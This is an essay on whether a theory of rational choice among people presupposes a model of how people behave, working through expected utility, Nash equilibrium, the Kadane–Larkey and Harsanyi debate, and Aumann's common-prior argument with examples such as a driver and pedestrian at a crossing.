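# Does a theory of rational choice among people imply a theory of how people behave?

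## Rational choice, games and models of behaviour

Rational choice theory is the study of how people ought to choose, given what they want and believe. Decision theory covers a single person choosing under uncertainty, while game theory covers several people whose results depend on each other's choices. How people actually choose is a different subject, studied mostly by psychologists and experimental economists. The two subjects share a good deal of mathematics, and both are relevant whenever the best choice depends on what others do, as it does for a driver at a junction or a firm setting a price.

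### Expected utility

Most decision theorists start from one rule: choose the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own lights. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. For an act A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

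where P_A(o) is the probability of o if the chooser does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

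If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 4.4, so the advice flips. The sizes of the numbers therefore matter as well as their order. These sizes are usually derived from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. If this person finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4 and all the advice stays the same.

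Rational choice does not require selfishness. A person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners has a higher utility for the gift.

### Choices against nature and choices among people

Whether it rains does not depend on a walker's plans. Economists call problems of this kind "games against nature", which Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, contrasts with games in which rational individuals interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one lies under a cliff that sheds rocks, and one has cobras on it. After watching for a while, the traveller might put the chance of death at 10% under the cliff and 20% among the cobras. The traveller can use these figures because neither the rockfalls nor the cobras' behaviour will change to mislead an observer.

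Suppose next that the traveller is a fugitive and a pursuer with a gun waits at the far end of one bridge. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, which makes it the obvious place to wait, so perhaps the fugitive should risk the rocks. But the pursuer can follow that reasoning too, which makes the cobras look better, until the pursuer thinks of that as well. Watching the cliff does not help the fugitive predict where the pursuer will wait.

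Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, distinguishes nature from other people. It is sensible to assume that nature's "moves" stay the same when the chooser's options change. If the walker buys a raincoat, the chance of rain is still 0.6. But other people pick their strategies in their own interest, so a change in one person's options can change which strategies are best for the others. For example, a fourth bridge would give the pursuer a reason to move.

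### Games, best replies and equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff, measured in utility, for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for every point at which the player might have to act. The fugitive's strategy is just a choice of bridge, while a chess player's would include a reply to every position that could arise. A table can show all of this for a two-player game.

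The best-known table is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two robbers. If both confess, each gets five years. If neither does, each gets two. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. Score these results 4 for freedom, 3 for two years, 2 for five years and 0 for ten, and write the first prisoner's payoff first:

| | Second prisoner confesses | Second prisoner refuses |
|---|---|---|
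| First prisoner confesses | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First prisoner refuses | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If the second prisoner confesses, the first gets 2 by confessing and 0 by refusing. If the second refuses, the first gets 4 by confessing and 3 by refusing. Confessing is better either way, so game theorists say it strictly dominates refusing. The same holds for the second prisoner. If both confess, each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had refused.

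Most games have no dominant strategy. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet but forgot to say where. If both go to the good café, each gets 10; if both go to the poor one, each gets 1; if they miss each other, each gets 0. What each friend should do depends on a forecast of what the other will do. If the other goes to the good café with probability q, going there has an expected utility of 10q and going to the poor one has an expected utility of 1 − q, so the good café is better if q is above 1/11. An act with the highest expected utility, given a forecast of what the others do, is a best reply to that forecast.

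A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best reply to the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to confess. The two friends have one equilibrium at the good café and another at the poor one, since neither would gain by going elsewhere alone. Encyclopedia.com's article *Game Theory* splits the idea into two requirements: each player's action is optimal given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct.

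The fugitive and the pursuer have no equilibrium in definite choices. If the fugitive is certain to use a particular bridge, the pursuer will wait there, and the fugitive would then do better to choose another. The game has an equilibrium only if the players can use mixed strategies, which means picking at random with fixed probabilities. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

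In the bridge example, suppose the fugitive cares only about getting across alive, and the pursuer only about preventing it. The pursuer's probabilities must make all three bridges equally good for the fugitive, or the fugitive would stop mixing. The pursuer therefore waits at the safe bridge about 40% of the time, at the rocks 34% and at the cobras 26%, and every crossing succeeds with a probability of just under 60%. By the same reasoning from the pursuer's side, the fugitive uses the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, so the most dangerous bridge is used most often. These are equilibrium strategies, and a best reply to some other forecast can be quite different. Against a pursuer who always waits at the safe bridge, the fugitive should take the rocks every time and survive with a probability of 90%.

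### Normative and descriptive theories

A normative theory of choice is about how people ought to choose, while a descriptive theory is about how they do. "Take the umbrella if that has the higher expected utility" is normative, and "people take an umbrella if the sky is grey when they open the door" is descriptive. Evidence bears on them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, but that this does not settle whether people should follow it.

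Yet economists use the same formula to recommend choices and to predict them. This is partly because the formula takes a particular person's beliefs and wants, expressed as probabilities and utilities, and yields an act. One can recommend that act to the person or predict that the person will perform it. The prediction needs the extra premise that the person performs the act the formula yields. Sugden, who reads the theory as normative, attributes any predictive power it has to a human tendency to act rationally.

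Some economists make the premise true by definition. Following Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on "revealed preference", they define a person's utility as whatever the person's behaviour consistently tends to bring about. "People maximise utility" is then a tautology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. On this view, a walker who leaves the umbrella at home has made no mistake, and the walker's utilities must be something like 4, 2 and 8. Most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, so people can choose against their preferences.

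Hammond more bluntly calls the mixing of normative and descriptive a "fundamental methodological error". He has four guesses about why economists make it. The first is inertia, since each generation learns utility maximisation from the last. The second is that the mathematics is clean, while realistic models of choice are messy. Third, he suspects a political motive: theorems about the efficiency of free markets carry moral weight only if consumers choose what is right for themselves. The fourth, that experiments support the model, would be the best explanation if it were true. Writing in 1997, he found the evidence mixed. In simple tasks with clear money stakes and a chance to learn, behaviour sometimes converged on the equilibrium of the game. He saw little sign of this outside such special laboratory settings.

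### Policies, rewards and planners

A human model is any rule that assigns probabilities to what a person will do in a given situation. It need not include what the person wants. Hammond borrows an example from the economist Daniel McFadden, in which a traveller can go from Milan to Como by train, red bus or blue bus. If the railway and bus stations are side by side, the traveller can compare all the timetables, and without better information we might give each option a probability of 1/3. If the stations are far apart, the traveller has to choose one first, so the probability of the train may rise to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each bus. These probabilities form a crude human model, even though they don't depend on what the traveller likes.

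Other human models start from what a person wants. To build one, we need terms for decisions made in sequence, where each choice changes the situation for the next. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) provide these in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. At each step, a person is in a state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with some probability. A policy specifies what the person does in every state. A reward function assigns a number, here between −1 and 1, to how good each action in each state is for the person.

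Suppose a teenager is deciding whether to start smoking, an example Hammond uses for another purpose. In the state "not started", the teenager can start or decline; in the state "started", the teenager can stop after a few years or smoke for life. The teenager would most like to smoke for a few years and then stop, and would least like to smoke for life. One reward function that fits these preferences assigns 0 to starting and to declining, 1 to stopping and −1 to carrying on.

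What will the teenager do? The reward function alone does not settle it. We also need to know how well the teenager turns wants into conduct, and for this Armstrong and Mindermann introduce the planner: a map from a person's reward function to the person's policy, including all biases and errors. Three planners, all applied to the same reward function, come out like this:

| Planner | Action in "not started" | Action in "started" | Total reward |
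|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | start | stop | 1 |
| Gives in to craving and does not foresee it | start | carry on | −1 |
| Gives in to craving but foresees it | decline | carry on | 0 |

The policy in the bottom row includes an action for a state that this teenager never reaches. That is part of what "full description" means. (Hammond himself treats the craving as a change of taste, where the table treats it as an error.)

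If p is the planner and R the reward function, the policy is π = p(R). A person's policy is a human model because it specifies what the person will do in each state. The policies in the table are extreme human models, with every probability equal to 1 or 0. A planner that picks the better action nine times out of ten would give probabilities in between. Nash had already described players this way in 1951, in a simplified three-player poker game. His "behavior parameters" were the probabilities of each action in each situation, and he solved for their equilibrium values. At equilibrium, for instance, if the first player has passed, the second opens the betting on a high card with probability 0.826 and bluffs on a low card with probability 0.044.

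So a planner and a reward function together yield a human model, but neither is enough alone. The planner specifies how a person pursues what they want, and the reward function is needed to specify what that is. Without a planner, the reward function doesn't determine what the teenager will do.

One can use these pieces in two ways. The first is to use a model of people to predict what others will do, then choose a best reply. The second is to observe what people do and try to infer the reward function behind it, which represents what they want. This is the aim of a family of machine-learning methods called inverse reinforcement learning. In both cases, one can ask how much of the required model of people a theory of rationality can supply, and how much has to come from somewhere else.

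## Why a rational choice among people needs a forecast of them

A car approaches a crossing with no lights as a pedestrian reaches the kerb. The driver can go or wait, and the pedestrian can cross or stop. They choose at the same moment, so neither can react to the other. Going while the pedestrian stops saves the driver some time, which is worth 10. Going while the pedestrian crosses means a collision, worth −100 to the driver. Waiting is worth 0 in either case. The pedestrian gets 5 for crossing in front of a waiting car, −1000 for crossing in front of a moving one, and 0 for stopping. With the driver's payoff first:

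| | Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | −100, −1000 | 10, 0 |
| Driver waits | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Let q be the probability that the pedestrian crosses. Going has an expected utility of 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q, and waiting has an expected utility of 0. So going is best only if q is below 1/11, about 9%. The driver should go in a town where one pedestrian in twenty crosses, because going then has an expected utility of 4.5, but should wait in a town where one in five crosses, because it is then −12. The driver has the same preferences and does the same calculation in both towns, so the rational choice differs only because the pedestrians behave differently.

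The pedestrian has a similar problem with a much lower threshold. If the driver goes with probability g, crossing is worth 5 − 1005g, so crossing is best only if g is below 1/201, or about half a percent.

Looking for a Nash equilibrium doesn't help the driver. (Go, Stop) is one: a driver who switched to waiting would drop from 10 to 0, and a pedestrian who switched to crossing would drop from 0 to −1000. (Wait, Cross) is another, since a driver who switched to going would lose 100 and a pedestrian who switched to stopping would lose 5. In a third, the driver goes with probability 1/201 and the pedestrian crosses with probability 1/11. So the driver learns that going is right if the pedestrian will stop and waiting is right if the pedestrian will cross, which was clear from the table. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, make this complaint about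 a different game with two equilibria. They argue that an outside theorist can be content to list both, but a player needs a reason to choose one strategy, which the list doesn't provide.

### The argument in four premises

In the general case, a is an act open to the chooser, h is something the other people might do, P(h) is the probability that they do it, and u(a, h) is the chooser's utility if both happen.

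1. The best act is the one with the highest expected utility, Σ P(h) × u(a, h), summed over everything the others might do.
2. The theory of rational choice fixes the form of this sum. It does not fix P.
3. In general, which act comes out best depends on P, so nobody can get advice from the theory until someone supplies P.
4. P says, with probabilities, what people will do in a given situation, so P is a human model.

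It follows that advice on how to choose among people presupposes a human model.

Like P, the utilities come from outside the theory, but the chooser is in a better position to supply them because they describe the chooser's own wants, while P describes somebody else. People who would choose by another rule, such as guarding against the worst case, might dispute Premise 1. A later section discusses those rules.

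Premise 3 requires the human model to be only as precise as the choice demands, and sometimes a rough one is enough. Few drivers could put a number on q, but this driver only needs to know whether it is above or below 1/11, and "hardly anyone steps out here" may be enough for that. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, suggest that exact probabilities are unnecessary when there are only finitely many acts and outcomes, and that a range will often do. If the driver's range for q is 1% to 5%, the rational choice is to go. If it is 5% to 20%, it includes 1/11, and the driver needs either better information or some further rule.

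A more serious objection to premise 3 is that nobody has to supply P, because a rational person already has one. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, there are probabilities and utilities for which those choices maximise expected utility. On this view, a driver with these payoffs who goes has shown that q is at most 1/11. This describes a driver who has already chosen, but it can't help one who is still deciding, because there is no choice yet from which to work out the probabilities.

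Larrouy and Lecouteux make this point against epistemic game theory, which models what players believe about each other. They argue that its practitioners first identify an equilibrium and then construct beliefs that would make it rational to play. Beliefs constructed this way can't be the player's reason for choosing. Some practitioners seem to agree. Larrouy and Lecouteux quote a 1995 paper in which Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger say that such a system of beliefs is a language for talking about a game and "does not suggest actions to the players".

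### Some model or a particular model

"A theory of rational choice among people needs a theory of how people behave" can mean two things. It can mean that we need *some* model of human behavior before we can work out what to advise. Or it can mean that the theory of rational choice entails a *particular* model, so that someone who knew only what rationality requires could work out what people will do.

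The argument supports only the first reading. If anything, premise 2 counts against the second, because a theory that leaves P open can't also have P as a consequence. Similarly, we need a train's speed to use the formula for travel time, but we can't work out that speed from the formula alone.

Under a test that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a rational person should not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Nau and McCardle apply this test to a player by treating the choice of one act over another as a bet. A driver who goes when waiting was possible has in effect accepted a bet that wins 10 if the pedestrian stops and loses 100 if the pedestrian crosses. That bet is acceptable if q is at most 1/11. A driver who waits has accepted the opposite bet, which loses 10 if the pedestrian stops and wins 100 if the pedestrian crosses, and is acceptable if q is at least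 1/11. Both drivers pass the test because neither bet is certain to lose, so a driver's rationality alone does not show whether the driver's q is above or below 1/11.

Now add a third act: staying put and leaning on the horn, worth −5 whatever the pedestrian does. Choosing this over waiting amounts to accepting a gamble that loses 5 in every case, and no forecast makes that acceptable. So the test rules out the horn, and it rules out nothing else. In general, as Nau and McCardle show, it requires each player to choose a strategy that is a best response to *some* distribution over what the others do. (They go on to add stricter requirements that apply to the players as a group.)

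Even someone who drives at full speed past a school gate, sure that no child will ever step out, passes the test. Most people would call that driver irrational, and might say that a rational person must also respect the evidence. That seems right, but the relevant evidence is about how children behave near roads, and someone has to collect it because a theory of choice doesn't supply it.

### Provision for irrational conduct

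*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory, already contains a version of the claim. In it, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern wanted a solution to consist of rules that tell each participant how to behave in every situation that could arise. In section 4.1.2 they consider the objection that a theory of rational behaviour doesn't need this much, because if everyone is rational, it only has to cover situations that come up among rational people.

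They reject this for two reasons. The first is that even in a perfectly rational community, bad luck can put people in situations far from the best ones, and the rules have to cover those situations. The second, which they consider more fundamental, is that the rules must provide for "the possibility of irrational conduct on the part of others". Suppose each rule in a set is optimal for the person following it, provided that everyone else conforms. If some people do better by not conforming, the rules look doubtful as a solution, especially if those who conform do worse. Anyone who wants to show that rational behaviour is superior to every other kind also has to say what it consists of when others behave irrationally.

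"Drivers wait and pedestrians cross" is a set of rules of this type. Each party does best by following its rule if the other does too. A driver who breaks the rule gains nothing and loses 100, so drivers have no incentive to break it. But a careless or drunk driver may break it anyway, and a pedestrian who crosses in front of one loses 1000.

A person can sometimes allow for irrational conduct without forecasting it. If a pedestrian can look before stepping out, the rule "cross once the car has stopped" allows for careless drivers without any estimate of how many there are. But when the pedestrian and the driver choose at the same moment, the pedestrian has to weigh the danger in advance, and it becomes too great at half a percent. The demand in section 4.1.2 therefore makes a forecast necessary only when the chooser has to act before knowing what the others do.

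Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not themselves assign probabilities to other people's acts. Earlier in the same chapter, they contrast Robinson Crusoe with a participant in an exchange economy. Crusoe faces only natural facts, and he can treat the uncertain ones statistically. The participant also faces variables that other people control, and von Neumann and Morgenstern deny that these can "be described by statistical assumptions", because the other people are following rational principles of their own. It probably also mattered that they defined probability as long-run frequency, as Larrouy and Lecouteux point out. Under that definition, it is hard to say what the probability of an opponent's move in a single game would be.

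This objection to premise 1 has some force when the chooser faces a single clever opponent, as the fugitive at the bridges showed. It has less force at the crossing, where a driver meets thousands of pedestrians, few of whom are trying to outguess that driver in particular, so the share who step out is a good statistic. But the figure of one in twenty describes pedestrians who face the current mix of drivers. If every car in town began to wait, pedestrians would presumably notice and cross more often, and the old figure would be out of date. The chooser therefore has to forecast what people will do in the situation the choice creates, so a human model has to cover different situations and can't just be a single number.

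Measuring such probabilities also raises a technical problem. A person's probability for an event is usually defined by the bets they would accept on it. But if a driver bets on whether the pedestrian crosses, the bet changes the driver's payoffs, and a pedestrian who knows about it may behave differently. Aumann and Dreze (2004), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, conclude that the standard construction of subjective probability does not apply to an adversary's choices in a game. They then show how to obtain the probabilities by a different construction, so the problem does not refute premise 1.

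### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Joseph Kadane, a statistician, and Patrick Larkey began a sharp debate about where P should come from, which ran in the journal *Management Science* in 1982 and 1983. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) took probability to be a person's degree of confidence, so that even a single move by a single opponent can have a probability. They argued that a player should form such probabilities from whatever is known about the others and then maximise expected utility.

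This would change game theory a good deal. Game theorists had put much effort into "solution concepts", rules such as Nash equilibrium that pick out which outcomes count as rational. Kadane and Larkey saw no need for them. They also found that several of the field's main distinctions become less important, including the one between two-player games and games with more players. A driver facing three pedestrians needs a forecast of what the three will do, and the calculation is the same as for one. The distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly becomes more important, presumably because earlier rounds are evidence about later ones. They recommended looking to "other disciplines such as cognitive psychology" for the source of the beliefs.

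John Harsanyi was an unlikely opponent, since he had brought Bayesian methods into game theory in the 1960s, for games in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In comments on the paper, Harsanyi (1982) objected that solution concepts describe what it means to act rationally when all the players expect each other to act rationally. Rejecting them, he argued, throws away the information that the players are rational and expect rationality of each other. He thought the real task was to find out how to choose the subjective probabilities "in a rational manner". He added that even where players don't expect complete rationality, game theory can help them arrive at reasonable expectations.

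Harsanyi is surely right that a player who has this information should use it. If the driver knows that the pedestrian is sober, attentive and does not want to be hit, he can rule out that the pedestrian will cross while sure that the car will go. But this is information about a particular pedestrian, or about pedestrians in general, and the driver has it from experience.

In the philosopher Isaac Levi's later account of the dispute, *Prediction, Deliberation, and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), whether the other players are rational is an empirical question, as is what they want. Kadane and Larkey denied that any principle of rationality obliges one rational player to believe that the others are rational, though they did not deny that one can study games by assuming that everybody maximises expected utility.

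A driver who is certain that the pedestrian maximises expected utility can conclude only that the pedestrian will cross if the pedestrian's own estimate of g is below 1/201, and will otherwise stop. To predict which the pedestrian will do, the driver has to know what the pedestrian expects of drivers. Aumann and others tried to solve this problem with the much stronger assumption of common knowledge of rationality, which the next section examines.

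Without some such assumption, rational players can reach any outcome. Say the driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the pedestrian will cross, and so goes. The pedestrian thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that the driver will go, and so crosses, with an expected utility of about 3. They collide, although each chose the best reply to a consistent forecast. (Go, Cross) is not a Nash equilibrium, since either of them would have done better by choosing differently. Levi reports that Kadane and Larkey had pointed out that players can meet every requirement of Bayesian rationality without reaching a Nash equilibrium or satisfying any other particular solution concept. At least one of the two had a bad forecast, but it was bad because it was wrong about the other person, and checking it for consistency would not have revealed this.

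Levi has a separate worry about theories in which the forecast also covers the chooser's own act. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he argues that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what they will do. If the driver is already certain of going, the driver has nothing left to decide. This worry does not affect the argument in four premises, because its P covers only what other people do.

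Other writers soon joined the dispute. Kahan (1983), in *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, called the two approaches virtually first cousins, but thought they differ in ways that matter to managers with real decisions to make. Alvin Roth and Françoise Schoumaker (1983), in *Some Further Comments*, reviewed the issues and brought in empirical results, which makes sense if beliefs about other players are an empirical matter. Rothkopf (1983), in *Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, discussed how the dispute bears on competitive bidding and proposed models in which behaviour depends partly on rational analysis and partly on other factors.

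Kadane and Larkey later made a broader criticism in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983). They argued that researchers on decision making often confuse normative and descriptive statements, that poor methods of testing models perpetuate the confusion, and that it hinders both useful advice and useful prediction. The game theorist Martin Shubik (1983) published a *Comment* on the paper in the same issue. In the crossing example, someone would be making this mistake if they treated (Go, Stop) as a recommendation to drivers when pedestrians fail to stop, and as a prediction about pedestrians when a driver asks why going is a good idea.

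The dispute is partly about what game theory is for, and both sides can be right about that. But both accept that a player needs probabilities for what the others will do. Crawford, an economist who works on how people reason in games, describes Nash equilibrium in *Strategic Thinking* (2024) as traditional game theory's built-in model of how people predict each other. The solution concepts that Harsanyi defended therefore contain a model of people too. Even Aumann, who had taken Harsanyi's side, later wrote with Jacques Drèze in *Rational Expectations in Games* (2008) that a player's beliefs about the others depend on the real-life context of a game as well as on its formal description. For example, the driver above faces the same table at the crossing in both towns but should act differently in each.

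Larrouy and Lecouteux try to partly satisfy both sides with a psychological account of how rational players form beliefs. They borrow the idea of simulation, in which people predict others by imagining themselves in the other's place and running their own decision-making on imagined inputs. The driver imagines standing at the kerb, wanting to cross safely and feeling certain that the car will wait. The imagined pedestrian crosses, so the driver waits. If the driver instead imagines a pedestrian who thinks the car will go, the imagined pedestrian stops, and the driver goes. The driver's choice therefore depends a good deal on which belief the driver first imagines the pedestrian holding.

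Simulation also fails if the other person decides differently. Larrouy and Lecouteux mention a player who always picks the act with the best worst case. At the crossing, such a pedestrian would stop every time, since the worst outcome is then 0 rather than −1000. A driver who simulated an expected-utility maximiser might wait for a pedestrian who was not going to cross. Simulation is a human model like any other, and its main assumption is that the other person decides as the driver does. Larrouy and Lecouteux cite experiments in which people rely too much on themselves when they predict others.

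### Dominant acts

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an apparent exception. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so neither seems to need a forecast. If act a beats act b against every h, then u(a, h) − u(b, h) is positive for every h, and an average of positive numbers is positive whatever the weights. Confessing is therefore the better choice whatever P is. Premise 3 includes the words "in general" because of cases like this.

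But a dominant choice avoids the need for a forecast only if the payoffs don't already assume one. Consider a driver who cares only about time, and for whom waiting is worth 0 whatever the pedestrian does. If the pedestrian stops, going is worth 10. If the pedestrian steps out, the driver expects them to jump back, which would delay the driver by a second or two, so going is worth 8. Going dominates waiting, but only because the 8 assumes that pedestrians jump back. If they don't, the payoff is −100 and going no longer dominates.

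The same can happen to the prisoners. The payoff of 4 for going free leaves out what the other robber's friends might do afterwards. If the first prisoner expects revenge that would lower that payoff by 2, confessing while the other refuses is worth 2, less than the 3 for refusing, so confessing no longer dominates. Any payoff table has to end at some point, so its numbers already include assumptions about what people do afterwards.

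The second condition is that the other person's act doesn't depend on one's own. The proof above relies on this, because it uses the same P for both acts. If the second prisoner can see what the first does and will copy it, the first is choosing between 3 for refusing and 2 for confessing. The first should then refuse, even though confessing is still better in each column of the table.

Few people would dispute that. The case is harder when neither prisoner can affect the other but the two think alike. Suppose the first prisoner believes that the second will make the same choice, whatever it is, with probability p. Confessing then has an expected utility of 2p + 4(1 − p), and refusing has an expected utility of 3p, so refusing has the higher expected utility if p is above 4/5. Larrouy and Lecouteux argue that players who predict each other by simulation can rationally hold beliefs of this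 kind, in which a player's forecast changes with the act the player is considering. Many decision theorists disagree. They hold that the first prisoner's choice can't affect the second's and is at most evidence about it, so confessing is still better.

It doesn't matter much here who is right. A prisoner who relies on dominance doesn't have to estimate how likely the other prisoner is to confess, but does have to assume that this likelihood stays the same whatever the first one does. This assumption concerns how the other person comes to act, and it could be false.

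## Can other people's behaviour be derived from rationality alone?

The driver at the crossing could not predict a rational pedestrian without knowing what the pedestrian expected of drivers. But a rational pedestrian presumably forms that expectation by thinking about a rational driver, who is also thinking about the pedestrian. If each knows enough about the other's rationality, perhaps they can work out these expectations from the payoff table. Harsanyi hoped for something like this when he objected to Kadane and Larkey.

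Game theorists make the idea precise with common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Sugden breaks this into three assumptions. The players have common knowledge of the payoff table, of the fact that each of them maximises expected utility while treating the others' strategies as uncertain events, and of every theorem that anyone could prove about the game. The third assumption makes the players perfect logicians, unlike real people, but it gives the derivation the best chance of succeeding.

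### From transparent reasoning to equilibrium

In 1987, Bacharach drew a consequence from these assumptions that he called transparency of reason. Suppose two players, Ann and Bob, have common knowledge of rationality. If Ann deduces a conclusion from the description of the game and the players' rationality, Bob can deduce it too and knows that she has, so neither can have a private insight into how to play.

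Sugden uses this to set out an argument for Nash equilibrium, the germ of which he finds in von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose the game has a unique solution, meaning that there is a proof, from premises that are common knowledge, that Ann must play some strategy s and Bob must play some strategy t. Then:

1. Ann and Bob both know the proof, because they know every theorem about the game.
2. Ann can therefore predict that Bob will play t.
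3. Ann is rational, so s must be a best reply to t.
4. By the same reasoning, t must be a best reply to s.
5. So s and t form a Nash equilibrium.

The argument assumes from the start that rationality singles out one strategy for each player. Its steps are valid, but they show only that those strategies would then be in equilibrium. Sugden compares this assumption to the one in decision theory that a rational person can rank any two options. In both cases, theorists want rationality always to give an answer, and they assume that it does.

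Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a shorter argument. The players can't all believe a forecast that is not a Nash equilibrium, because at least one of them would then prefer to do something other than what it predicts. He concludes that when a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium must be the only rational prediction. This follows if the players all share some forecast, but the argument doesn't apply if Ann expects one thing and Bob expects another.

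### Matching pennies

The premise of a unique solution runs into trouble even in a game with a single equilibrium. In Sugden's version of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if they match and Bob wins if they don't. A win is worth 2 if Ann chose heads and 1 if she chose tails:

| | Bob plays heads | Bob plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays heads | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Ann plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

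No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always rather switch. If Bob plays heads with probability q, heads is worth 2q to Ann and tails is worth 1 − q. These are equal when q is 1/3. If Ann plays heads with probability p, heads is worth 1 − p to Bob and tails is worth 2p, which are equal when p is 1/3. So the only Nash equilibrium is for each player to play heads with probability 1/3. Each could do this by rolling a die and playing heads on a one or a two.

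If the game has a unique solution, this has to be it, by the argument above. But rationality doesn't require Ann to roll the die. She should play heads for certain if she thinks q is above 1/3, and tails for certain if she thinks it is below 1/3. If she thinks it is exactly 1/3, heads and tails are both worth 2/3, and so is every mixture of them. The expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of its parts, so it can never be higher than both. No belief Ann could hold would therefore make rolling the die better than every alternative. Since rationality doesn't uniquely require the only candidate for a unique solution, the game has no unique solution.

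### Mixtures as beliefs

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) does without the die. Each player simply picks heads or tails, and the 1/3 is the probability Bob assigns to Ann playing heads, and the probability Ann assigns to Bob playing heads. If this works, a proof about rational players would supply the forecast P that the driver was missing.

Aumann's theorem assumes that the players have common knowledge that each of them maximises expected utility given their information. It also assumes that they have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Before learning anything private, they would all have assigned the same probabilities to everything, including what each of them would later learn and do.

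These assumptions imply that the players are in a correlated equilibrium, a more general idea than Nash equilibrium. If a chance device privately suggests an act to each player, the suggestions are a correlated equilibrium when no player can gain by ignoring their own while everyone else follows theirs. A traffic light at the crossing would produce one if it let the car go half the time and the pedestrian the other half. Where nothing links the players' information, as Sugden assumes for matching pennies, their beliefs must form a Nash equilibrium.

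With a common prior, each player initially gives the other's actions the same probabilities as the other does. Ann knows that no information could lead her to play heads unless heads was optimal for her. If it isn't, she and Bob both give zero probability in advance to her playing it. In matching pennies, the only beliefs that satisfy this condition for both players are 1/3 and 1/3.

Sugden finds this result "astounding". When Ann thinks Bob will play heads with a probability of 1/3, she is indifferent between her two options. Yet some information is supposed to make her choose one of them. Since it can't be a reason for thinking that one option is better, Sugden reads it as a psychological impulse. Both players must then believe that the impulse towards heads has a probability of exactly 1/3. This is a conclusion about how Ann's mind works, drawn from premises that contain no psychology.

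He does not dispute that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. But if rational players are free to believe something else about Ann's impulses, then the assumptions can't all be true, and the common prior looks like the weakest of them.

Harsanyi had suggested another solution in 1973. If each player's true payoffs differ from those in the table by tiny amounts that only that player knows, Ann always slightly prefers one side of the coin, so she needs no impulse to choose. Sugden replies that this avoids the problem only by denying that a game could have exactly the payoffs in the table.

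Aumann defends the assumption that players have a common prior by pointing out that we treat probabilities differently from tastes. People often ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other for wishful thinking, but it would be silly to ask an expert what one's tastes should be. He sees no rational basis for disagreement between people who have always had the same information. Sugden answers that evidence may support more than one reasonable belief, so reason may permit two people with the same evidence to disagree, even though it doesn't require them to. Aumann needs the further premise that any body of information leads to exactly one rational set of beliefs, which Sugden considers as much an act of faith as the premise that every game has a unique solution.

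Aumann himself shows how little remains if the common prior goes. In the following game, Bob pays Ann the amount in the table, so whatever one wins the other loses:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays middle | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann plays middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Ann plays bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The standard theory of such games recommends top for Ann and left for Bob, so that Ann wins 1. Suppose instead that both avoid those strategies. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that play ends at one of the two 9s, while Bob thinks the chance is only 1/3. Ann then expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, and Bob also expects to win 3. Each is making the best choice given their beliefs, and each expects to profit at the other's expense. Aumann takes examples like this as a reason to keep the assumption of a common prior, but they also show how much his conclusion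 depends on it.

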